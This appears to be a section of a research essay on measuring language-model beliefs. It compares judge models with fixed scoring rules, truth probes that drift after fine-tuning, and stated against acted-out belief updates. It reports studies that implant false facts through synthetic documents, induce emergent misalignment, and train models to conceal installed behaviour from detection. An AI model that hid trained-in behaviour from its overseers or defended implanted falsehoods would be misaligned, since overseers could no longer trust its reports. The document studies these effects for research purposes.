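A judge sometimes reads a model's answer more accurately than a fixed rule does. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models about up to 105 moral stories in six languages. In one condition, the models had to begin their reply with "yes" or "no". A fixed rule scored the opening word, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the whole sentence. Both scores came from the same text, so a change in the model's answer can't explain the difference between them.

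The readings disagreed on 3.3% of the replies that both could score after plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and on 31.3% after negative questions. A model that disapproves can answer "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" with "No, I don't agree" or "Yes, I do not agree". The rule counts every "yes" as agreement, so it gets the second reply backwards. How often this happens depends on the language, the model and the exact wording. In English, the rule's mapping fitted only 22% of replies to questions of the form "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", but 99% of replies to "Don't you think?".

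Huang and colleagues then compared scores story by story. After negative questions, scores from the opening words and the judged sentences had a median correlation of 0.67 and differed by an average of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judged sentences agreed more closely with sentences that the models wrote without having to begin with "yes" or "no", with a correlation of 0.94 and an average difference of 0.07. This suggests that the opening word was the faulty reading. Stronger judge settings agreed with the judged reading of the sentence in 93–96% of the conflicts checked after negative questions, but in only about half of those checked after plain questions. Some of the 3.3% is therefore probably judge error.

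### Agreement through shared bias

A self-report and a judge's score can also agree because both contain the same bias. Suppose each reading is the sum of the model's belief, a tendency to favour balanced language, and noise. The belief accounts for 20% of the variance, the tendency for 40% and the noise for 40%. If both readings share the tendency and their noise is independent, their correlation is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and two-thirds of it comes from the tendency rather than the belief.

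The responsiveness result from Contreras may be a case of this. The trait covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, and self-reports of it were much more strongly associated with the ratings of the three model judges (.53) than with those of the human raters (.18). None of the judges rated a model from its own provider. The association with the judges rose to .67 after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. With only model judges, these self-reports would have seemed fairly valid.

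The evidence is only suggestive. The difference between .53 and .18 had a p-value of .04 in a single uncorrected test. The judges also rated all 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour while people rated only 300, so part of the difference could be noise in the human averages. Correcting for unreliability raises the human figure from .18 to .26, still well below the judges' .53. The pattern also did not hold for every trait. For guardedness, self-reports had a slightly negative correlation with both the judges' and the people's ratings.

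Model judges also share errors with one another, as the earlier results on majority votes showed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

judges. For ten open-weight judges with r = 0.21, that is about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for a panel of nine. The near-perfect agreement between Pradhan's two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a human check adds more than a third model would. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*,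 reports such a check. Two model judges scored political answers with a correlation of .92 between them, but the correlation with a human coder was .74. Shared bias could explain the difference, though so could noise in one person's coding.

Two channels can also be equally accurate without being interchangeable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave four model families choices between two drugs, policies or software tools, each described by four attributes such as safety and durability. They fitted a logistic regression to each model's past choices and used it to infer which attribute had driven each new choice. The inferred attribute matched the one the model named as most important in 61.0% of cases, and the one a judge scored as most decisive in 61.3%. Picking an attribute at random would match 25% of the time. With those totals, both channels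 could be right about the same choice in as few as 22% of cases.

That judge was the same model in a fresh conversation, so it could easily share the model's misconceptions about its own choices. Its answers were more stable than the self-reports but no closer to the inferred driver. When Freedman and Toni reordered the prompt or sampled again, the judge named the same attribute in 69% of comparisons, against 62% for self-report.

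The regression doesn't give the true cause of a choice either, but an intervention supports it. In 314 cases where the model's stated reason differed from the inferred driver, removing the information about the inferred driver changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated reason. Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. When one attribute clearly dominated, the self-report disagreed with the regression in only 11% of cases. These results concern reasons for a choice, not belief in a proposition, so the 61% doesn't apply to rent control.

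### Answers that the judge can't score

Every judge needs a rule for unclear text. Qian's judge could answer "no position" or "unjudgeable", while Huang and colleagues left out sentences that took both sides, added conditions or took no position. In Huang and colleagues' data, 99% of the yes/no openings gave a definite answer, but only 85% of the freely written sentences did. Using the judged sentence instead of the opening word would therefore drop many of the ambivalent replies.

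Unclear answers make two readings hard to compare when the share of such answers changes between them. Suppose a judge scores a model's statements on 100 claims at 80 each. After a debate, 60 statements still score 80, and the other 40 are so hedged that the judge marks them as unclear. If the researcher compares only the claims with two scores, the average stays at 80 and the debate seems to have had no effect. Leaving out the unclear claims works when refusals are unrelated to changes of belief, but here it removes exactly the claims that changed. Scoring the unclear statements at 50 gives an average of 68, but it treats a refusal to take sides as a moderate opinion. From the scores alone, the researcher can conclude only that the average lies between 48 and 88, depending on whether the 40 missing scores are all 0 or all 100.

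Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 is a real example. Simulated users revealed their politics and then asked whether abortion should be legal, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (never) to 10 (always). When refusals count as 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, which looks like almost no change. But among the answers that took a position, strongly liberal users got an average of 9.2 from Grok 3 and only 3.9–4.7 from Grok 4.3, depending on how often they had pressed for an answer. Grok 3 also took a position mostly with liberal users and almost never with strongly conservative ones, while Grok 4.3 answered many more conservatives. Dropping the refusals and averaging the rest would therefore mix the change in Grok's answers with the change in which users received one.

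The effect of the missing answers depends on how many there are. Timoneda estimated how far each system's position on abortion moved towards the user for each step on a five-step scale of political identity, then recalculated it with the refused answers filled in at the extremes.

| System | Share refused | Estimated movement per step | Range with refusals filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
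| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | −2.55 to 2.59 |

GPT-5.5 moved towards the user regardless of what its missing answers would have been. The 65 answers in which Claude took a position aren't enough to show even whether it moved towards the user or away.

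## Does a probe keep its meaning when the model changes?

A probe doesn't need an answer from the model, so it avoids the refusals and hedged speeches that cause problems for a judge. But a researcher fits the probe to one model's activations, and further training can change how those activations encode truth. Suppose the rent-control researcher has an open-weight model and, instead of staging a debate, fine-tunes it on a thousand articles about housing policy. The probe gave the claim a score of 1.4 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the researcher can apply the original probe to the new activations (a frozen probe) or fit a new probe to them (a retrained probe).

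The frozen probe has the same numbers in it as before, but they may no longer point at truth. Suppose the truth direction was (1, 0) in the original model and is (0.58, 0.81) in the fine-tuned one. The cosine between the two is 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. If a statement moves one unit along the new truth direction, the frozen probe registers only 0.58 of it. The probe also registers 0.81 of any movement along (0.81, −0.58), which is at right angles to the new truth direction. So its loading on truth has fallen, and something unrelated to truth has leaked into the reading. (A frozen probe that follows a model through a long dialogue faces a milder version of this problem, because only the context changes.)

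Retraining the probe adapts it to the changed model but also gives it different weights and a different offset. Subtracting the old probe's score from the new probe's score therefore compares readings from two different instruments, even though both come from the same channel.

### Fifteen historical personas

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used both kinds of probe to test whether a model that plays Darwin comes to represent Darwin's beliefs as true. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 main personas were ten historical figures and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they used 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and another 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona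 would have rejected.

The study induced the personas in four ways. The first was a system prompt describing the character. The second placed up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life before the test, without naming anyone. The third, persona fine-tuning, trained the model on 300 answers written in character. The fourth, character training, trained the model towards a written constitution for the character and then on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, the study included models with emergent misalignment, which become harmful on unrelated subjects as well after training on narrowly harmful data (here, bad medical advice).

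The probes were logistic classifiers fitted to 800 true and 800 false statements. For persona fine-tuning, the study applied each of the two probes to each of the two models and averaged the raw scores over 30 personas, including fictional and contemporary ones.

| | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.89 | −1.32 |
| Persona-trained model | −1.24 | −1.61 |

Someone who used the original probe before the training and the retrained one after it would report a fall of 0.72. The training accounts for 0.35 of that fall when measured with the original probe and 0.29 when measured with the retrained one, so between 51% and 60% of the fall is an artifact of switching probes. The two probes' directions had a cosine of about 0.97, and they ranked 14,400 statements almost identically for the Darwin model, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so the artifact is a difference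 in the level of their scores.

Other kinds of training rotated the truth direction much further. For emergent misalignment, the cosine between the old and new probes was 0.58 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.49 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 in Qwen 2.5 14B. The paper contrasts the 0.58 with the 0.97 for persona fine-tuning, but the two come from different layers. At layer 56, where the 0.58 was measured, the cosine was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training, so a large rotation isn't specific to emergent misalignment. The old direction may also still work despite a low cosine, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, quite different directions can separate the same true and false statements.

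### Known statements as anchors

Prompts alone can shift raw probe scores substantially. At layer 30 of Llama, a persona's system prompt lowered the average score of simple true statements by 2.38, falsehoods the persona believed by 0.91, and matched falsehoods the persona would have rejected by 1.88. The persona's own beliefs therefore rose by 0.97 relative to the matched falsehoods, even though their raw scores fell. Taken literally, the raw scores would mean that the model playing Darwin had come to doubt plain facts and to doubt the aether more than before.

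Chat formatting shifts the scores too. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe to plain text and applied it to statements known to be true or false inside the model's chat template. It still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56 of Llama and 99% of the time in Qwen, close to its roughly 98% on plain text. They conclude that the formatting changes the probe's offset but not its direction. For Llama this holds only in the deeper layers. At layers 24–30, the probe did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements, so the layer 30 figures above are less trustworthy. The relative rise under a system prompt was similar at layer 56, at 0.86.

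Their remedy is to put every score on a scale fixed by statements whose truth is known:

calibrated score = (raw score − mean of false statements) / (mean of true statements − mean of false statements).

Known falsehoods then average 0 and known truths average 1. Psychometricians call such known statements anchor items. The subtraction removes a change in the intercept, and the division removes a change in the loading. Suppose the known falsehoods average −4 and the known truths average 4 before the fine-tuning. The rent-control claim's raw score of 1.4 then becomes (1.4 + 4) / 8, or 0.68. After the fine-tuning, the averages are −5 and 1, and the claim's raw score is −0.95. The raw score has moved from the "true" side to the "false" side, but the calibrated score is (−0.95 + 5) / 6, which is still 0.68.

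The result depends on which model supplies the anchors. For character training, the study used the same trained Llama models each time to measure how far the persona's false beliefs rose relative to the matched falsehoods.

| Probe direction | Anchors measured on | Relative rise at layer 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Trained model | +0.20 |
| Frozen | Original model | +0.04 |
| Frozen | Trained model | +0.39 |

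The last two readings use the same direction but differ almost tenfold. A shift in the offset would cancel out of a relative rise, so the likely cause is the division by the distance between known truths and falsehoods. That distance was probably much smaller along the old direction after training, and dividing by a smaller distance magnifies the same movement and any noise in it. All three readings are positive, so we can be fairly confident that there was a rise, but not of its size. For a related finding, even the direction of the change depends on the probe. The retrained probe showed that character training lowered the model's credence in modern truths that the persona's era rejected, but the frozen probe did not confirm this. A behavioural test supports the retrained probe's result, since the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model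 did.

The emergent misalignment result was more robust to retraining the probes. On statements denying historical atrocities, frozen probes with the original anchors gave a lift of 0.48 in Llama and 0.52 in Qwen 3 8B, while retrained probes with their own anchors gave 0.29 and 0.16. Probe rotation therefore can't have created the effect, though the two estimates for Qwen differ by about a factor of three.

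If training made a model slightly more likely to accept falsehoods of every kind, scores for the known falsehoods would rise too, and the calibration would reset them to 0 and hide the change. The rent-control researcher should therefore choose anchors that the housing articles don't touch, and also check a separate set of unrelated facts. In a Llama model trained on three harmful datasets at once, the lift on statements about atrocities reached 0.51, but part of that lift also appeared on harmless factual controls.

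### Probe lifts and defended claims

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the calibrated lifts with two behavioural measures. In the first, they attributed a false claim to the model, objected that many experts disagree, and had a judge decide whether the model stood by the claim. In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
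|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model answered as the character in 98% of its replies to questions about its name, era and occupation. But the probe showed little change in how the model represented the character's false beliefs, and the model usually gave those beliefs up when challenged, often without leaving the role. This suggests that it was playing the character without adopting its beliefs. Emergent misalignment produced a much larger change on the probe and made the model far more committed to false claims.

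A larger lift in the table doesn't always come with a higher defence rate, though. Character training produced less than half the lift of emergent misalignment but a slightly higher defence rate. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, the lift was 0.17, more than the table gives for character training, but the model defended only 3% of the claims. The lift for emergent misalignment also covers only statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible, whereas the 56% defence rate covers 13 categories, including ordinary facts. The model defended falsehoods at high rates even where the probe's scores had barely changed, and across the 13 categories the lift did not significantly predict the defence rate.

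The defence rate is also an imperfect measure of belief. The persona-trained models defended only 65% of true statements that the persona accepted, so even a firm belief need not score near 100%. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of its falsehoods but only 35% of ordinary truths. By that measure, it would believe the falsehoods more than the truths, but the probe placed even its most affected falsehoods closer to the false anchors than to the true ones.

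Within the persona-trained models, the channels agreed somewhat about individual statements. The defence rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was 0.21, so the probe score accounts for about 4% of the variance in which statements a model defended. Some of that correlation could arise because plausible statements score higher on the probe and are also defended more often, but the change in a statement's score during training still correlated at 0.15 with whether the model defended it.

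### Implanted facts under challenge

Historical personas come with whole sets of beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead implanted single false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and measured how deeply the model held them. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious errors, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity.

The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. Mechanistic editing altered the weights that link a subject to an attribute. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and reports, that treated the fact as true.

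One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model directly about baking temperatures in an open question. They also gave it a downstream task, programming a smart oven, without mentioning the fact, and asked about consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery. They then challenged the model by telling it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the fact, or having a second model argue against it for four turns. A judge decided whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

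Prompted models used all but the most glaring false facts in downstream tasks about as readily as models trained on synthetic documents did. When challenged, however, the prompted models often abandoned the false facts, while the document-trained models mostly kept defending them and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. Mechanistic editing did poorly on most of the tests. Even the document-trained models were inconsistent across questions. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

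The researchers trained a probe, a classifier on the edited model's activations, using 200 true and false answers to unrelated questions, then applied it to the true and false answers to a question about the implanted fact. They counted the fact as believed only if the probe classified both answers wrongly, the false one as true and the true one as false. By this standard, both prompting and synthetic documents succeeded for most facts outside the most glaring category. A researcher using only the standard probe would have rated the two methods about equally, although one of them produced beliefs that a short argument could overturn.

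A stricter test, adversarial probing, searched for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. For models trained on documents, these probes detected most of the false facts, but they missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before it. These results are consistent with those from the standard probes, because a false fact can lie on the "true" side of a general truth direction and still differ from genuine knowledge in some other direction.

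Refusals affected one of the open-question readings. The original model refused to answer questions about events after its training data ended about 50% of the time. After the document training, it refused about 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report scores only for the questions that the model answered, so the readings before and after cover different sets of questions. Suppose there are 100 questions. The original model answers 50, and 35 of those answers agree with the false fact. The trained model answers 80, and 72 of those agree with it. The reported score rises from 70% to 90%. If the model had answered every question, the first score could have been anything from 35% to 85% and the second anything from 72% to 92%, so the true change could be anything from a 13-point fall to a 57-point rise.

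### Do the studies conflict over prompting?

Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe still mostly classified falsehoods as false under a persona prompt. In their study of implanted facts, Slocum and colleagues found that a probe usually classified a prompted falsehood as true. One possible reason for the difference is that Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, while Slocum and colleagues put it in the model's own turn, as the answer to a question. A model could easily represent a sentence differently when the model itself is asserting it.

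Sturgeon and colleagues report that scoring statements the other study's way did not change their results much, but the appendix they cite contains a different check and no figures for the rescoring. Slocum and colleagues kept the statement in the model's turn but tried a second format, ordinary conversation instead of multiple choice. In that format, the probe scored implanted facts as only moderately true. However, it also scored the false facts as fairly believable in the original model, so it may work less well on conversation. Neither result settles whether the statement's position matters.

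The content of the prompts is a likelier explanation. A prompt for Darwin describes how he spoke and the limits of his knowledge, but leaves the model to infer that he would have accepted the aether. The other study's prompts state the false fact and argue for it, and the researchers chose the best of 20. The two studies also score probes differently. One measures how far a falsehood's score has moved from those of known falsehoods toward those of known truths, and the other counts how often two answers swap sides. Running both sets of prompts with the statements in both positions, and scoring them all on the same calibrated scale, would show how much each difference matters.

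Slocum and colleagues also read their standard probe while the system prompt told the model to scrutinise its beliefs. The implanted facts then scored as less true, and the drop was larger for prompted facts than for those from synthetic documents. So at least part of the apparent gap between the probe and the challenges arose because the model was under pressure when its behaviour was tested but not when the probe was read.

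### How far a frozen probe drifts

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* checks a frozen probe more thoroughly than the other two studies do. It compares two ways of training a model on synthetic documents. The usual way is to train the finished chat model directly. The alternative, which the paper calls grafting, is to train the earlier base model and then add the resulting change in weights to the chat model. The documents in these experiments describe an invented AI company and its assistant, and the paper tests whether training on them also makes the model treat unrelated fictions as real.

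The researchers fitted probes to the original chat model and applied them unchanged to every trained version. They first tested the probes on known statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. The measure is AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. They then used the probes to tell real entities, such as Marie Curie, from fictional and made-up ones. The figures for trained models are averages over four sets of documents.

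| Model | Known statements, in chat format | Real against invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained directly | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The paper concludes that the probes keep their accuracy. That seems fair for Llama, but it is generous for the directly trained Qwen. The probe's AUC on that model was still about 0.98 on plain text, but it was 0.90 in chat format and fell to 0.87 when the system prompt named the invented assistant. Checking the probe only on plain text would miss most of the drift.

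AUC also depends only on the ranking of the statements. A probe's scores could all fall by the same amount, or shrink into a narrow range, and its AUC could stay perfect. This matters for the paper's other probe result, the average probability that an entity is real. For the directly trained Qwen, the probe's average fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. The token probabilities instead changed mainly for made-up entities, rising from 6% to 60%, and stayed at about 91% for real ones.

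The gap between real and made-up entities shrinks in both channels, so both indicate that something changed. But a frozen probe that had lost much of its sensitivity would also pull high scores down and low ones up, even if the model's beliefs had not changed. Retraining the probe would help separate the two explanations, as would comparing the average scores of known true and false statements before and after the training. If the distance between those averages had also shrunk to a third, as the gap between real and made-up entities did, lost sensitivity alone could explain the probe's result.

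A frozen probe can also seem to improve. After further training taught the Qwen models to conceal the behaviour that the documents had installed, the probe's AUC for separating real from invented entities rose to 0.91, above the original model's 0.84. Learning concealment is unlikely to have improved the models' knowledge of which entities are real, so the extra training may have made the old direction a better separator for some other reason.

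### What else a truth probe might track

All of this assumes that the original probe measured belief. A classifier that separates true sentences from false ones may have learned something that correlates with truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text or how well it coheres with its context. This is why accuracy is only one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, which also require that the model use the representation. The objection is especially serious for Sturgeon and colleagues, because a claim about the aether is a plausible falsehood with a long history in print, unlike the plain errors that the probe learned from.

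A second probe provides a partial answer. It was trained to separate old false beliefs that a persona would hold from matched falsehoods it would reject, and it was 95% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The truth probe scored the old beliefs at −1.10 and the matched falsehoods at −0.97, both far below the 0.41 it gave to truths that the persona accepted. So the truth probe is not simply measuring what the persona would say. If it tracked how often people have asserted a sentence, it should probably have scored the old beliefs higher than the matched falsehoods, but it scored them slightly lower. This is weaker evidence against a coherence account, since the aether doesn't cohere with modern physics either.

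To meet the requirement that the model use the representation, Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which pushing activations along a truth direction made models answer more truthfully. That is evidence that models use truth directions in general, but it doesn't show that a direction fitted to simple facts also affects what a model says about contested claims like the one on rent control.

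A probe can also rely heavily on surface text. Classifiers that saw only the words of a question matched many of Ghosh and colleagues' probes. Slocum and colleagues found a related problem when they examined one of their adversarial probes. Besides features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, it relied on features for how normal or conventional something was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have recognised the style of the training data. The researchers had included implanted *true* facts partly to prevent this. When they left those out, the probes detected more of the false facts, presumably because anything that looked synthetic now counted as false. For this reason, they don't treat a detectable difference as proof that the model disbelieves a fact.

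Freezing the probe gives a before-and-after comparison some protection against the problem of wording. A classifier that saw only the words "Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing" would give them the same score both times, so wording alone can't change the score. But the model may process the same words differently after training, for instance because housing has become a familiar topic, and this could change a frozen probe's score even if the model's belief hasn't changed. Retraining the probe removes this protection, because the new probe may rely on different features of the text. The researcher can check for this by fitting a text-only classifier to the same training statements and comparing its accuracy with each probe's.

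## Do different channels register the same update?

If every channel registered the same amount of change after an event, a researcher could measure the gap between two channels once and use it to correct every later comparison. Three studies have each measured the same events with several instruments. In all three, the size of the change depends on the instrument, and in one, the direction does too.

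### Stated choices and judged actions

Geng and colleagues had pairs of models from different developers debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Before and after ten rounds of debate, each model chose between two opposing statements, rated its agreement from 0 to 100, and picked an action. GPT-5-mini then judged the stance of that action.

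| Model | Stated choices that changed | Average movement in agreement | Judged actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 points | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 points | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 points | 17.8% |

GPT-5 changes its stated choice more than twice as often as Claude, but the two change their actions about equally often. Claude changes its stated choice much less often than DeepSeek but changes its actions much more often. The pattern also held when one model tried to persuade the other with one of five techniques, such as giving facts or appealing to values. On average across the debates and all five techniques, GPT-5 changed 64% of its stated choices and 42% of its actions, while Claude changed 24% of its stated choices and 40% of its actions.

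The two kinds of self-report also differ on which technique had the most effect. Of the five techniques, appeals to values changed the fewest of GPT-5's stated choices (60.8%) but moved its agreement ratings the most (35.6 points). Stated choices changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes of action kept accumulating, so the ratio of the two depends on when the conversation stops.

Geng and colleagues conclude that belief and behaviour are correlated but not always interchangeable, and they suggest that actions also reflect task demands and safety constraints. Some of the disagreement could also come from different thresholds for stated choices and actions. If a model switches its stated choice at a belief of 0.5 and its action at 0.4, a fall in belief from 0.6 to 0.45 changes the choice but not the action, even though both depend on the same belief.

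Noise could explain another part. If a model's action favours one side 80% of the time regardless of what happens between two trials, the actions will differ in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The rate at which actions change does seem rather insensitive to what happens between trials. In a second experiment, models read long political texts or did web research on the same subjects. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated choices after reading and 10.8% after research, but its actions changed 23.3% and 24.7% of the time. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changes of action became more common as the persuasion went on.

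The reading experiment also shows how much switching channels could change the results by itself. Before reading anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the conservative side in 33.3% of its stated choices on political questions but in only 25.7% of its actions. A researcher who recorded choices before the reading and actions after it would see a fall of 7.6 points even if the texts had no effect. That is close to the largest net shift that reading produced in Gemini, which was 8.6 points. For GPT-5 the starting shares were 21.6% and 21.4%, so the same switch would produce a fall of only 0.2 points.

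### One estimate or five

Actions and statements are different ways to measure a belief, but Jhang found large differences even between two formats in which the model writes percentages. The main experiment covers 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. Every item describes an everyday situation and adds one sentence that makes a statement about it more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a water festival nearby weakens that inference. The table gives the average movement in the expected direction and the share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) for six configurations.

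| Model | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five weighted estimates | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 6.3 | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 10.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 15.3 | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 22.8 | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.6 | 32.3% | 23.3% |

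Across all 15 configurations, asking for five estimates changed the movement by −13.7 to +0.5 points and cut the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. OLMo-2 seems to respond to evidence more than gpt-oss-120b does when asked for a single estimate, but it responds less than half as much as gpt-oss-120b when asked for five.

With a single estimate, 29% of the evidence sentences left OLMo-2's probability unchanged. With five estimates, almost none did, but the share that moved it in the wrong direction rose from about 17% to about 40%. Multiplying the smaller movement by a constant could therefore restore the average movement but not the responses to individual sentences. The stronger models showed a milder version of the same pattern.

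The scoring rule affects the movement as well as the level. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the most weight showed the most movement, the weighted mean less, and the plain mean least. For Gemma 31B, these three readings differed from the single estimate's movement by +0.6, −2.9 and −7.0 points. These data can't establish which reading is best, because the dataset gives the direction each sentence should move a reasonable person but not how far.

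Jhang does not report the average starting probability for each format, but the side experiment on gpt-4o-mini lets us approximate the result of a mixed-instrument comparison. In that experiment, the weighted mean averaged 8.7 points below the single estimate, and the evidence moved the single estimate by 21.6 points and the weighted mean by 13.2. If strengthening and weakening sentences move the model equally far, the four possible comparisons are as follows.

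| Format before → format after | Strengthening sentence | Weakening sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate → one estimate | +21.6 | −21.6 |
| Five estimates → five estimates | +13.2 | −13.2 |
| One estimate → five estimates | +4.6 | −21.9 |
| Five estimates → one estimate | +30.3 | −12.9 |

The same strengthening sentence appears to raise the probability by 5 points or by 30, depending only on which of the two formats the researcher uses first. A researcher who switched from one estimate to five would also conclude that the model responds much more strongly to bad news than to good news, though the asymmetry would come entirely from the change in format.

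### Four signals in one dialogue

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked open models short factual questions and followed each answer with one of four replies. The user asked the model to answer again, said that the answer was correct, objected and gave a wrong answer, or objected and gave the right one. Tran then measured four signals for the model's answer before and after the reply:

- the confidence the model stated;
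- sequence likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens;
- P(True), the probability that the model picks "true" over "false" when asked about its own answer;
- a frozen probe, fitted on the model's first answers to predict whether they were correct.

These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions, with every signal on a scale from 0 to 1.

| User's reply | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
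|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says it is correct | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects, gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects, gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the model was asked again without new evidence, its stated confidence fell while its likelihood and probe score rose. When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5%, but stated confidence fell. Averages can also hide large changes. In those same dialogues, P(True) rose by 0.15 where the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one and fell by 0.41 where it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

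How well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones also changed. Before the user objected with a wrong answer, stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 56% of the time, and likelihood did so 85% of the time. After the objection, stated confidence did so 73% of the time and likelihood 63%. A researcher who chose likelihood based on the first reading would therefore have the less accurate signal for the second.

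Tran found that on 81 answers that were wrong both before and after the user asked again, P(True) rose by only 0.012 but the probe's score rose by 0.38, as if the model had become much surer of its errors. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth. The probe's rise was just as large on the 67 answers that stayed identical, so it doesn't depend on a change in wording.

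This result does not hold for most of the models when the probe is scored on held-out questions. On the questions used to fit the probe, Tran found a rise in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, probably because of overfitting. The probe scores the wrong answers it was fitted on close to 0, so almost any later change in the activations raises the score. On held-out questions, the score still rose by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. It rose by 0.07 in Qwen2-7B, which could be chance, and fell in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

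Qwen2.5-7B was also the only model whose stated confidence fell after all four replies, and in Phi-4 it rose after all four. So the signals disagree in every model that Tran compared this way, but the pattern differs between models. These comparisons are exploratory. Before collecting the data, Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell.

### Updates measured against Bayes' rule

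In the three studies so far, nobody knows how far the model should have moved. Games can provide a standard. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated games against an opponent who could be one of two types. Bayes' rule fixes the correct update after each move:

change in log-odds of type 1 = log(probability of the move under type 1 / probability under type 2).

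If type 1 plays A 60% of the time and type 2 plays it 30% of the time, seeing A should raise the log-odds of type 1 by log 2, or 0.69. A player who started at 50% for type 1 should move to 67%.

Sobotka and colleagues compared the probe's updates and the updates in the model's stated beliefs with these ideal updates. In the early rounds, the probe's updates correlated much more strongly with the ideal updates than the stated updates did. Both correlations then declined, and by round 10 the probe's correlation had fallen below half its starting value. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's updates were also about the right size at first but later became too small. The two channels therefore register the same move differently, and a correction estimated in round 2 would probably be wrong in round 10.

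Sobotka and colleagues trained the probe to predict the hidden facts of the game, so it recovers the most accurate information a linear classifier can find in the activations. The model may not use that information when it states a belief or chooses a move, so the probe's better performance doesn't show that it measures what the model believes.

### Is there one belief behind the readings?

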